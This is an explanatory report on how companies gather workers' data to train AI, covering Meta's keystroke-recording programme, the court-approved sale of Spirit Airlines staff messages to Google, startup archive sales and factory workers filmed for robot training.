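Salesforce, an American business software company, reported a far larger reduction in customer service staff than Commonwealth Bank attempted. Chief executive Marc Benioff said on a podcast in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, a fall of more than 40%, because AI agents had taken over part of the work. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of people into other jobs and no longer needed to fill support vacancies, so the difference of 4,000 is not a count of layoffs. Benioff had a commercial reason to credit AI, since Salesforce sells the same kind of agents to other companies.

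## Meta's recording of keystrokes and screens

On 21 April 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told employees in the United States that software on their work computers would record what they did, and that it would use the recordings to train AI agents. Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) and suspended it two months later, after an engineer warned that anyone in the company could open the data. Meta stated its purpose openly, whereas it is unclear whether Commonwealth Bank or Klarna trained their bots on records of staff at work.

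### What the software captured

MCI recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites and took occasional snapshots of the screen, according to a Reuters report on the internal memos, carried by Khaleej Times as *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). It covered more than 200 apps and websites, TechSpot reports. One of them was Gmail, so the software could record private email that an employee read on a work laptop. Meta did not run MCI in Europe because of privacy law and worker protections there, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

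A research scientist at Meta wrote in the announcement that the company's models had trouble with everyday computer tasks, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. An agent that writes good code can still fail to file an expense claim if it can't pick the right category from a menu. The menu appears only after a click, may need scrolling, and closes if the pointer slips off it.

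Suppose an employee chooses "Travel" from a menu to categorize an expense claim. The log records a click, a short movement down the screen and another click. A snapshot taken while the menu is open shows that the last click landed on "Travel". Together, the log and snapshot show what was on the screen and what the employee did, and a model needs both to learn by imitation. For a keyboard shortcut, the keystroke log matters more, because the screen shows only the result, not the keys pressed.

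Each purpose-made demonstration in OpenCUA comes with an instruction, but Meta recorded employees during their ordinary work, so a developer would have to infer the goal of each sequence of actions. If screen snapshots are infrequent, many clicks will also lack an image of what the employee clicked on.

### Menu skills or expertise

Meta gave two reasons for recording its own employees, which suggest different uses of the data. Spokesperson Andy Stone said that agents that do everyday tasks on computers need "real examples of how people actually use them", such as clicking buttons and navigating menus. Almost any office worker could supply such examples.

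Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave staff another reason at a meeting in late April. He said AI models were in a phase where they "learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire for such tasks, DIGIT reports. The labour media organisation More Perfect Union published a leaked recording of his remarks the day before the May layoffs, according to Common Dreams.

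Choosing from a menu takes little intelligence, so Zuckerberg's argument makes sense only if the model also learns what employees decide to do, such as which file an engineer opens after a test fails. If it does, the recordings could help Meta automate its employees' own tasks as well as give its agents a general skill.

AI companies were short of such data. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said in 2024 that a lack of data was the biggest obstacle to many of the abilities developers wanted, and that no pool of valuable agent data was "just sitting around anywhere". Platformer reports that Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025 and put Wang in charge of its new AI team. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that in January 2026 OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload real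 presentations and spreadsheets from past jobs, with confidential material removed. Meta could instead collect data from its existing employees without interrupting their work.

Chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth wrote in a memo the day before the announcement that the longer-term aim was for agents to "primarily do the work" while employees would "direct, review and help them improve." Agents should also "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" so that they would do better next time. Airbnb had tested this method of learning from staff corrections, and Bosworth's plan would extend it to a whole company. He did not explain how Meta would train these agents, but Stone acknowledged that MCI data would be one of the inputs.

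Under Bosworth's plan, agents would do most tasks and employees would only supervise them. The number of employees Meta would then need depends on how often the agents require help.

### Assurances without an opt-out

Stone said Meta would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance. He also said safeguards would protect "sensitive content", but did not explain which data the software would leave out. Zuckerberg told staff that no humans were reviewing the recordings and that "Content is sort of stripped out as much as is possible."

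Employees questioned Bosworth on Meta's internal network, and Platformer obtained screenshots. He told them the project had completed a privacy review, "the usual kind". He suggested that those worried about Gmail not check personal email on a work computer. When one employee asked how to opt out, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop."

Meta had a reasonable case, since it owned the laptops, told staff what it was collecting before the general rollout, and promised to use the data for a single purpose. Recording keystrokes to rank staff would threaten them more directly. But employees could not check Meta's assurances, and had to keep the software running whether or not they believed them.

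Removing content also conflicts with Zuckerberg's reason for collecting the data, because a model needs that content to learn how employees think. It can learn a keyboard shortcut from a log without any words in it. But to learn how a good engineer diagnoses a fault, it needs the error message she read and the question she typed to a colleague.

Staff feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They also asked how Meta would keep users' personal information out of the recordings. Some feared they were helping to build their own replacements. Meta's contractors, including content moderators, had long worked under much closer monitoring, as Platformer points out, but close monitoring was new to its well-paid permanent staff.

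### A petition wins 30-minute pauses

In the week it announced MCI, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. The layoffs began on 20 May. That day, fliers on office walls urged employees to sign a petition against the recording, Common Dreams reports.

By early June the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to Boing Boing's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026). The pause helps an employee who is about to open a bank statement, but it's less useful when a colleague unexpectedly messages her about an illness, because the software may capture the message before she can react. GMX (2026) reports that one employee told the BBC the change was "just an attempt at damage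 control". The petitioners demanded that Meta scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever."

The petition eventually gathered more than 1,800 signatures. That is about 2.5% of the roughly 72,000 people who remained after the layoffs, but it probably understates the opposition, because Meta recorded only its American staff and some people may have hesitated to sign while the company was cutting jobs. The signatures also don't show how many people objected to building substitutes for their work. Another worker told the BBC that many employees supported better AI at Meta but objected to how the company had introduced the programme.

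### Recordings open to the whole company

According to Outlook Business, Meta discovered on 18 June that employees could access the MCI databases without authorisation, and vice president Stephane Kasriel confirmed that its first fix failed. On 22 June, an engineer posted a security notice warning that everyone at the company could access the data. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that Meta at first said only that it was investigating.

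Staff then posted many critical comments on internal forums, and Meta paused the programme the same day. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that the company told a reporter about the pause before it told staff. A former employee who had campaigned against MCI called the lapse "a mess" that staff had expected.

Stan (2026) writes in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* that the exposed material reportedly included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe), according to Tom's Hardware. While its investigation was still under way, the company said it had "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly accessed the data, which is weaker than a finding that nobody did.

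If the reports are accurate, Meta had stripped out much less content than Zuckerberg's remark suggested. A manager who wrote a review on a recorded laptop would have left it in the data, so the presence of performance data does not show that Meta broke its promise about performance reviews. But while the databases were open, any manager could have looked up a subordinate's private messages. Meta's promise to limit its use of the recordings gave employees little protection without control over who could read them.

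Business Standard reports that MCI was still suspended in mid-September. Meta had not cancelled it, but indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. An optional programme would probably yield fewer and less representative recordings. Lawyers, personnel staff and others who handle confidential material have the most reason to decline, so a model would be trained on less of their work.

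Meta has not explained how it used the two months of recordings, or whether it trained any model on them. The recordings may have improved its agents' use of menus and shortcuts, or Meta may never have used them.

### Engineers drafted to produce training data

Meta also assigned engineers to produce training data as their main work. In March 2026 it created a team called Applied AI to improve its models' coding. It wanted to use these models in agents that could do most of the building, testing and releasing of Meta's products. In April it began moving software engineers it considered strong to the team.

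The unit grew to about 6,500 people, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026). Many had not asked to move, and employees called the transfers "the draft". Together, the layoffs and transfers affected about 20% of Meta's workforce, according to *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (The Star, 2026).

TechSpot reports that part of the work was writing software engineering problems for AI training. Such problems can be used for reinforcement learning if they come with automatic tests. An engineer who has spent years fixing a system knows which faults are realistic and which shortcuts a careless programmer would take, so writing good problems draws on tacit knowledge that a record of clicks would mostly miss. Writing them also takes engineers away from the systems they know.

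Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to data labelling and other work to train Meta's models, on top of the layoffs. Some teams told him that the people they lost had critical knowledge nobody else shared.

Some engineers found the work repetitive, and staff nicknamed the unit "the gulag". In June, one employee took over a livestream open to thousands of colleagues to insult an executive. Stan reports that even Bosworth called the reorganisation "atrocious". The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026) reports that in late June, about six weeks after the main transfers, Meta told the drafted staff in a memo that it would "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to continue. Some have since returned to their old teams.

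Meta said that data from Applied AI helped train a model it released in July, but it has not said the same about MCI. The only staff data confirmed to have helped train Meta's models in 2026 therefore comes from people who wrote training material on purpose, not from the background recordings that caused the larger protest.

### Were the layoffs connected?

Many employees saw the recording and the layoffs as parts of one plan to replace them. A Reuters investigation in August, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), partly supported this view. In January, Zuckerberg and his senior executives had drawn up Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation. They expected AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, with smaller teams supervising it. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. They planned layoffs for May and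 another round of restructuring for November.

Meta confirmed that Project OT existed but disputed what the figure of 60% meant. It said the scenarios applied to some teams, excluded several major units, and always allowed for reassigning people instead of laying them off, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. The company moved staff to priority areas, including the production of training data. "We didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise", Meta said in a statement quoted in Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*.

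Gergely concludes that the employees were right, and that Meta's AI projects were meant to let it lay off as many people as possible without losing output. The planning documents support the view that Meta hoped to need fewer people for the same work. They do not show that anyone lost a job because of MCI, and the timing makes this unlikely. Reuters reported in March that Meta was planning large layoffs, weeks before the general rollout of the recording software. Meta had been recording most of its American staff for about a month when the layoffs came. To replace workers with an agent trained on the recordings, it would have had to clean the data, train the agent and deploy it across the company within that month. Meta had another reason to cut costs, since it planned to spend up to $135 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

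A weaker connection is plausible. Meta may have cut jobs partly because it expected to have agents that MCI was supposed to help build, not because the agents were ready. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* describes Project OT as the apparent link between the layoffs and the recording, and both fit an expectation that agents would soon do most of the work.

They were not ready by the summer. Changes to Meta's internal software had risen 220% in a year, but the number of new or improved features that reached users had risen only 36%, according to an internal post by Bosworth. Serious technical and security incidents were up 40%, and staff spent 70% more time dealing with them. These figures mostly concern AI-written code, so they are weak evidence about the computer skills MCI was meant to teach.

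On the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave. Reuters could not establish why. Possible reasons include the disappointing performance of Meta's AI agents and the employee revolt. The share of favourable answers in Meta's internal staff survey fell from 74% to 55% over the period. Zuckerberg told the remaining employees that he did not expect more company-wide layoffs in 2026, which did not rule out smaller cuts that year or company-wide layoffs in 2027.

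At a staff meeting in July, he admitted that the development of agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected." He predicted that they would improve within three to six months.

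## The sale of Spirit Airlines' staff messages to Google

Meta collected data from its own employees, but AI developers can also buy records that other companies' employees produced. Companies that are closing have the most reason to sell. The largest known sale of this kind is Google's $10 million purchase of the internal records of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt American low-cost carrier.

### Prices for a failed startup's archive

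SimpleClosure, an American firm that handles the legal and practical work of shutting down startups, began offering data sales in April 2026. Its clients can sell their code, emails, documents and messages from Slack, a workplace chat program. SimpleClosure works out which data a client can sell, estimates its value and removes personal information before the buyer gets it, according to TechSpot. One client, the captioning company cielo24, sold 13 years of records, including jokes on Slack, according to beSpacific, citing *Forbes*. Another client, Keelan Miskell, got about $25,000 for the code of his cryptocurrency startup and expected roughly $15,000 more for its chats, documents and design files, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*.

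By April, SimpleClosure had arranged almost 100 sales, typically for $10,000 to $100,000 each. They totaled more than $1 million, according to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*. Unless the true total was much higher, the average sale was close to $10,000. By October, the firm had arranged more than 150 sales and expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year. Either prices had risen steeply or the two totals measure different things.

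Other firms have joined the trade. The AI training company Turing announced in December 2025 that it was buying code, design documents, test logs and internal wikis from defunct startups, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). Sunset, a rival of SimpleClosure, values an archive by the company's headcount and age, the amount of data and how the team used its tools. Protege, which helps companies judge whether their data is fit to sell, had handled at least $100 million of deals in 2026 by August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to 凤凰网. SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its model Grok, according to Constantin's *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (2026).

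Buyers also approach companies that have not failed. In late June, the software startup Warmly announced that the larger company HubSpot would acquire it. Eight days later, Warmly's founder, Max Greenwald, received an email from Mercor, which supplies training data to AI labs including OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's chats, code history, project records, files and transcripts of staff meetings. Greenwald received several similar approaches over the next few days and turned them all down, 凤凰网 reports.

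A founder like Greenwald can refuse because he controls the archive, but the employees who wrote most of it usually can't. SimpleClosure assures buyers that it removes personal data and credentials but does not mention asking employees in its pitch, according to Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026).

Without published tests of how much real workplace data helps, a founder selling a chat archive cannot tell whether $15,000 is generous or far too low.

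### From shutdown to auction

Spirit stopped flying on 2 May 2026, during its second bankruptcy. Novaknown reports that about 17,000 people lost their jobs with roughly an hour's warning. Spirit ran its own liquidation, supervised by a New York bankruptcy court, and put its data up for sale with its other assets.

Google won the auction in mid-August with a $10 million bid. Mercor bid $7.5 million and became the backup buyer, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*. Micro1, another AI data company, made a late bid of $12.5 million. It said it would exclude sensitive employment material and delete the original records once it had processed them. Google kept the deal because the auction had already closed.

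Court filings give very different counts of what Google bought. SmarterArticles reports the higher ones, from a filing released in November.

| Type of record | Earlier count | November count |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | about 100 million | about 1.9 billion |
| Microsoft Teams chats | about 500 million | about 664 million |
| Shared documents and files | 20.6 million | 91 million |
| Lines of software code | about 30 million | about 30 million |

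The email counts differ by too much for rounding to explain. The larger figure may count every recipient's copy of the same email. Most press reports have kept using the lower numbers, even after the court approved the sale.

The data also included about a million timesheet records, payroll data, calendars, financial databases and 175,658 employee records, some dating back to 1986. Spirit left out its 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50.2 million records from its loyalty programme, according to GW Media Relations' *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026).

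Google said the data could help it improve its products and AI models. When a storm closes an airport and a flight loses its crew, the messages may show how schedulers searched for replacements and why they rejected some options. The timesheets show who eventually worked the flight. A developer could combine these records into a demonstration of crew scheduling, like the IT ticket described earlier, or use them to rebuild the situation for an AI agent to practise in.

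### Passengers had more protection than staff

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA objected to the sale in August. It argued that Spirit and Google had written the privacy terms to protect customers, although most of the confidential material was about employees. The terms protected most types of customer data but not staff time cards, travel records or tax forms, according to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit's Data to Google*.

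The messages may have been more sensitive than the forms. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) point out in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly* that the messages could contain conversations about health, religion, family life or organising against management. Both are lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which filed a brief supporting the union.

The union asked the court to exclude all flight attendant data but did not oppose the auction. *'Adding insult to injury'* (Hong, 2026) reports that the union told the court it did not want to stop Spirit from making money from its data and that "the flight attendants' interest is in confidentiality". The union's president, Sara Nelson, went further in a public statement carried by CWA, its parent organisation. "Our data simply is not for sale", she said. "We did not and do not consent."

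Google replied that a third party would remove personal information before the transfer, so Google would receive none. That defence depends on how well the removal works.

Opposition grew in the autumn. The software company Springshot warned that some of the data might be its intellectual property, according to Law360's *Spirit Data Sale To Google Draws Objection From Springshot*. In October, 121 federal lawmakers, led by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Steven Horsford, criticised the sale in a letter. A privacy ombudsman had recommended that the court approve the sale, but Novaknown reports that her review covered only customers. By 11 November the court had postponed its hearing five times.

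### How a code can lead back to a name

De-identification means removing or altering details so that records can no longer readily be linked to a person. Under the original contract, whoever did this for Spirit also had to preserve "referential integrity across the data set", a database term meaning that a reference in one record still points to the right entry in another.

The simplest way to keep a worker's records linked without using names is to replace each name with a code and use the same code everywhere. If a flight attendant is P-2081 in the chats, she is also P-2081 in the timesheets and employee records. Developers need these links because, if the names were just deleted, the data would not show whether the scheduler who proposed a replacement crew also approved the overtime.

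But the same links help anyone who wants to find out who P-2081 is. In an invented example, a flight attendant asks her supervisor for a day off to attend a custody hearing. The supervisor finds someone to cover the shift. A week later, in the same thread, she thanks her colleagues for a cake. With every name replaced, this much remains:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Chat, 6 March 2024 | P-2081 asks P-0417 for Thursday off because of a custody hearing |
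| Timesheet, 7 March 2024 | P-2081 did not work |
| Chat, 13 March 2024 | P-2081 thanks colleagues for the cake that marked her 25 years at Spirit |
| Employee record | P-2081, flight attendant, Detroit, hired in March 1999 |

Suppose 400 of Spirit's 17,000 employees were flight attendants in Detroit, two of them had joined in March 1999, and one of those two had posted a photograph of the cake on her public profile that week. Anyone who put these facts together would know that she was P-2081. They could then use that code to look up her custody hearing, her pay, every shift she worked and every message she sent.

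It takes surprisingly few details to single someone out. If the details are unrelated to each other, the expected number of people who match all of them is

M = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here N is the number of employees, k is the number of known details, and each p is the share of employees who fit one detail. Three details that each fit one employee in 26 narrow 17,000 people to about one. Real details often overlap, so identifying someone may take a few more, but a long-serving employee's messages contain thousands.

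Each way of reducing the risk makes the data less useful for training. Giving each worker a new code in every thread would stop an outsider from joining the chats to the timesheets, but it would also stop the developer. It would not hide P-2081's hearing either, since the cake is mentioned in the same thread. Vaguer dates and places would make her harder to find, but a model cannot learn to reassign crews from data that lacks the airport and the day. Removing the private remarks would reduce the data's usefulness the least, if software could find them all. But if 1% of the 600 million messages contain something private and the software catches 99% of those, it would still miss 60,000.

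The union feared that someone could still reconstruct information about "identifiable individuals or small identifiable groups". Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji make the same argument and add that advanced AI systems can infer details about a person that aren't in any record. Nelson called identifying people from the data "very easy", according to Novaknown, but nobody has published a test of her claim on Spirit's records. Linked records carry this risk, but its size depends on how the codes work, how much text the de-identifier removes and who gets access.

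### What the unions won

The unions withdrew their objections on 9 November after Google agreed to new terms, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Lane found the procedures for preparing the data complied with data protection law.

| Issue | Terms in August | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger data | Profiles and loyalty records left out | Still left out |
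| Sensitive staff files | No specific exclusion | No health or medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety or disciplinary records, or identity documents |
| De-identification | By a third party that Google would choose and pay | A process the union calls more rigorous |
| Check on the result | No formal role for staff | Review by an independent assessor, chosen in consultation with the unions |
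| Re-identification | Promise not to do it intentionally, in terms written for consumer data | Ban on attempting it |
| Handling by Google | Data to stay in de-identified form | Also a secure environment and confidential treatment |
| Training AI to do the recorded work | Allowed | Allowed |

Keeping some files out of the sale is the most dependable gain, because nobody can re-identify people from records that Google never receives. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji report that Spirit had already agreed by October to leave out medical and drug-testing records, so the dispute had produced some of these exclusions before the final settlement.

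Excluding files by type leaves gaps, however. Spirit will hold back the testing file that records a failed alcohol test, but the employee may also have told a colleague about it on Teams. It is unclear whether the exclusions cover such messages or leave them to the de-identifier. Smalley's list of excluded categories does not include payroll data or timesheets, so their protection also seems to depend on de-identification.

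That makes the independent assessor important. Google was originally going to choose and pay the company that removed the names, and staff had no formal way to check its work. An assessor could look for cases like P-2081 before Google receives anything. How much this helps depends on whether the assessor can reject a batch of data or only comment on it. Shepardson (2026) reports the review in *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* but does not say what happens if the data fails it.

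The ban on re-identification adds less protection than it seems to because, like the earlier promise, it covers only deliberate attempts. Novaknown notes that the earlier promise did not cover what a model might infer about people from the messages. Later recipients are another risk, although the original terms already extended to any company that buys access from Google, according to Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out that Google is buying tons of Spirit employee* (2026). Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever such a dataset is "copied, licensed or breached", someone finds a way to connect the data. At Meta, recordings of staff were open to the whole company within two months of the programme's announcement.

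In October, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji warned that neither the union nor individual employees could enforce a promise Google made in its contract with Spirit. Spirit could, but it is winding down. It is unclear whether the settlement lets the unions enforce the terms themselves.

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA called the outcome historic in *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026), and it did win protections that both the seller and the buyer had left out. Employees of a failed startup would struggle to do the same, because few have a union and many such sales happen privately, without a court hearing where anyone could object. Experts in Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* described the case as a chance for unions to influence privacy standards early.

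### Google may still train substitutes

The reported terms do not prohibit Google from training AI agents to do the work recorded in the messages. Smalley reports that experts expect the messages to be useful for training agents to do professional tasks.

Even perfect de-identification would not stop a company from copying workers' skills. Suppose a scheduler knows from experience that crews from one base can reach a nearby airport faster by van than on the next flight. If she suggests the van in a chat, the de-identifier removes her name and leaves the suggestion, which is what a developer wants. Privacy rules protect workers from exposure, but the suggestion doesn't reveal who she is, so the rules do not prevent a company from using it.

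Flight attendants had less at stake here than some of their colleagues. Staff messages contain little of the work of serving passengers and checking a cabin, but much more of what crew schedulers, maintenance planners and payroll clerks do. So a union representing cabin crew had good reason to concentrate on confidentiality, which mattered to its members whatever Google built.

Spirit's jobs had already disappeared in May, so any job losses from its data would happen at other companies, perhaps including those that have since hired former Spirit staff. Nick Heiner of Surge AI told *TIME* that the purchase makes sense for a company that believes its agent "is going to generalize into the rest of the economy", SmarterArticles reports. Schedulers at other airlines may have more to lose from such an agent than Spirit's former cabin crew, but they had no part in the bankruptcy case.

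Whether Google can build one from this data is unknown. The court approved the sale only in mid-November, and Google has reported no results.

### About 1.7 cents a message

The simplest estimate of the price divides the whole bid by the number of emails and chats in the earlier count:

$10,000,000 ÷ 600,000,000 ≈ $0.017

The $10 million price works out to about 1.7 cents a message, or about 0.4 cents using the higher counts from November. Divided by the 175,658 employee records, the same price is about $57 a record. These results cannot be added together, because each calculation applies the full price to only one part of the sale.

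All of them overstate what Google paid for that part, since the sale also included code, documents and financial data. But Google also agreed to pay for the de-identification, according to Huxiu's *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026), so its total cost is higher than its bid.

The auction did not show the most a buyer would pay, because Google only had to beat Mercor's $7.5 million bid. Micro1's late offer came to about 2.1 cents a message for a smaller dataset, which would have excluded sensitive employment material.

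Other prices suggest that an archive's value depends little on how many messages it contains. Mercor was willing to pay up to $300,000 for one startup's records. Chinese traders have quoted 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400) for one complete workplace record, which would buy more than 80,000 messages at Spirit's price. A plausible reason is that most messages teach a model very little. Thousands of them probably just confirm a meeting, and a developer must search for the few threads that follow a hard problem through to its solution. Huxiu points out that Spirit's price is also far below what established sources of training data earn, such as the $60 million a year that the discussion site Reddit gets for a licence.

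Messages that are worth almost nothing individually can be valuable together. The low price per message also doesn't reflect the harm done if one of them exposes a custody dispute.

### Where the $10 million goes

There is no sign that former staff were paid for their messages. Novaknown reports that they get none of the proceeds and that the lenders who financed the bankruptcy are paid first. The reported settlement terms concern privacy and include no payment to workers. After the settlement, Spirit said it was continuing to maximise value for its creditors, according to Shepardson.

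Some former employees are also creditors, because Spirit still owes them wages. They could eventually receive part of what the liquidation raises, but this would not be payment for their data. They would receive any wages owed above a legal limit only after the lenders are paid, and Novaknown expects little to be left by then.

Spirit's managers had a more direct interest in the price. Days after the shutdown, the company asked the court to approve payments to its top three executives that would depend on how much the asset sales raised, including the data sale. It also asked for up to $10.7 million in retention bonuses for the 130 to 140 people winding the company down, or about $76,000 each. That maximum was more than Google's bid for the data.

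Even if Spirit had given the full $10 million to the 17,000 people who lost their jobs, each would have received about $588. Dividing the money fairly would have been difficult, because a scheduler who wrote detailed messages every day for ten years contributed far more than someone who joined in April.

The case against paying the staff is that Spirit had already paid them to write the messages. They wrote them as part of their jobs, unlike experts whom data companies hire to record themselves. But when they agreed to their wages, they could not have expected an AI developer to buy the messages, and some say they have not been paid in full. When the union filed its objection in August, Nelson told Hong that Spirit still owed flight attendants for vacation and sick leave they had earned.

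## Factory workers filmed to train robots

Spirit's messages contain little about the physical work its staff did, because people rarely write down how they use their hands. A sewing manual includes the instruction to fold the hem, but not how hard to pull the cloth or when to let go with one hand and steady it with the other. Grip is just as hard to describe. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), an employee of Objectways, an Indian company that collects robot training data, said that many Indians eat from steel plates, and that a robot that learned to grip those could crush a ceramic one.

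Robots already weld and spray paint in factories, where every part arrives in the same position. They struggle with cloth, which shifts and stretches as they handle it. Developers hope robots can learn such skills from millions of hours of recorded handwork, much as language models learned to write from internet text.

### Cameras, suits and remote control

Imitation training requires examples that pair a situation with an action, and ordinary video doesn't record the action in a form a robot can use. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), a paper on a two-armed robot, each action is a list of 14 numbers: six joint positions and one gripper command per arm. A video of a tailor doesn't contain these numbers, but developers can get them by having a person steer a robot through the task or by estimating them from recordings of people.

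| Method | What it records | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Head-mounted camera | Hands, objects and the order of the steps | No force or touch, and no direct measurement of hand position |
| Hat with several cameras and motion sensors | The same, plus the position of head and hands in three dimensions | No force or touch |
| Motion-capture suit or gloves | Movement of the body's or hand's joints | Needs a camera as well to show the objects |
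| Handheld gripper | A person doing the task with a claw like the robot's | The person can't work as she normally would |
| Remote operation | The robot's camera images and the commands that moved it | Needs a robot for every recording |

The hat in the table is the RoboCap, which weighs 250 grams and has six cameras. *RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 hours of recordings that workers in 11 countries made with it during paid shifts. Operating a robot remotely gives the most directly usable data but costs more. In China, this data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, compared with 100 to 300 yuan for data recorded without a robot (易, *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, 2026).

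The 2026 survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* explains how the EgoScale project turned cheap video into robot actions. Software estimated the position of 21 points on the hand in every frame, then converted those positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. A model learned to predict those angles from the images. The developers then trained it on about 50 hours of recordings of people working with gloves and with wrist cameras arranged like the robot's, and about 4 hours of recordings from the robot itself.

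None of these steps recovers the force a worker applies. A tailor can feel whether two layers of cloth have slipped apart, but 易 points out that a camera records her fingers and not how hard they press.

### Egocentric-10K

In November 2025 the American startup Build AI released 10,000 hours of first-person ("egocentric") video from 85 factories. According to *Egocentric-10K*, Build AI's description of the data, the average worker contributed 4.68 hours, which implies about 2,140 workers. Each wore a single wide-angle camera on the head. The 192,900 clips are silent, typically three minutes long, and sorted by factory number and worker number. Each worker's folder includes lens measurements so that developers can correct distortion in the picture. The release does not include hand positions, as *Zeva-Ego* (2026) notes, so anyone who wants robot actions has to estimate them.

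Build AI does not name the factories or their country, or say whether the workers agreed or what they were paid. The software company Voxel51, which republished clips from one of the factories, says they were recorded "during normal work operations", so the workers in that factory, at least, seem to have been doing their ordinary jobs.

The licence allows anyone to copy and alter the footage and to sell products based on it. The download page showed almost 63,000 downloads in one month. If a worker objected now, she could not get her recordings back, even if Build AI deleted its own copy.

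A month after its first release, Build AI published ten times as much video in *Egocentric-100K*. Its figures imply about 14,200 workers, again with no information on consent or pay. Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* says these workers are in Southeast Asia and reports that Build AI's collection reached about a million hours in April 2026.

### Two garment factories near Delhi

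More is known about filming by Egolab.AI, a company that two teenagers founded in India in January 2026 and sold to Build AI in March. In late March and early April, tailors and packers at two unrelated garment companies near Delhi, Pearl Global and Pearl Apparel, wore Egolab's cameras. Pearl Global supplies brands such as Zara and Gap. This filming took place after Egocentric-10K was released, so Egocentric-10K can't include the footage.

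Workers at Pearl Global told the Indian news site Scroll that they earned 20,000 to 30,000 rupees a month for 12-hour shifts, six days a week. A tailor there gave a lower figure in The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), an openDemocracy investigation based on interviews with 20 workers. He earned 15,108 rupees a month (about £115) for eight-hour shifts with little overtime, and his pay rose to 18,500 rupees in April after strikes across the region. The longer shifts may explain much of the difference. The workers got a carton of mango drink for wearing the cameras.

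Workers heard different reasons for the filming. Visiting executives told some workers that they wanted to see how people spent their shifts. Personnel staff at Pearl Apparel told others that clients would see the quality of the work and place more orders, which would lead to raises. One supervisor called it "training". Managers were often guessing, because senior management had not told them what the cameras were for.

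The explanation about monitoring was partly true. Egolab offered factories free efficiency reports in return for letting it film. According to its sample report, workers were idle for 2.2 hours a day, spent 51% of that time socialising, and had gathered near one camera wearer between 2:00 and 3:30 pm. Meta, by contrast, had promised not to use its recordings to assess performance.

Egolab's sales material describes the workers as volunteers who can withdraw at any time. Workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent, in writing or aloud. When Scroll asked Arnav Kabra, Egolab's head of business operations, about this, he said the company had obtained consent "in our own way" and did not elaborate.

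Some tailors at Pearl Apparel suspected that the cameras were for AI. They opened the devices, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips with their voices on them. Egolab says it mutes voices and blurs faces before passing data on, but the workers had no way to check this. At Pearl Global, many learned of the link to robots only when a video of the factory went viral. Most of the workers Scroll met doubted that a robot could replace them. "It might be easy to stitch a shirt," one said, but a coat "takes real skill."

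Workers complained that the cameras heated up and gave them headaches. Supervisors told them to put the cameras back on, but many kept taking them off, and a manager at Pearl Apparel said that no one wore a camera for all eight hours. The filming stopped after about two weeks. The India Forum's article presents the end of filming as successful resistance, which is plausible, since interrupted footage is worth less. But the strikes over pay were happening at the same time, and neither company has explained why the trial ended.

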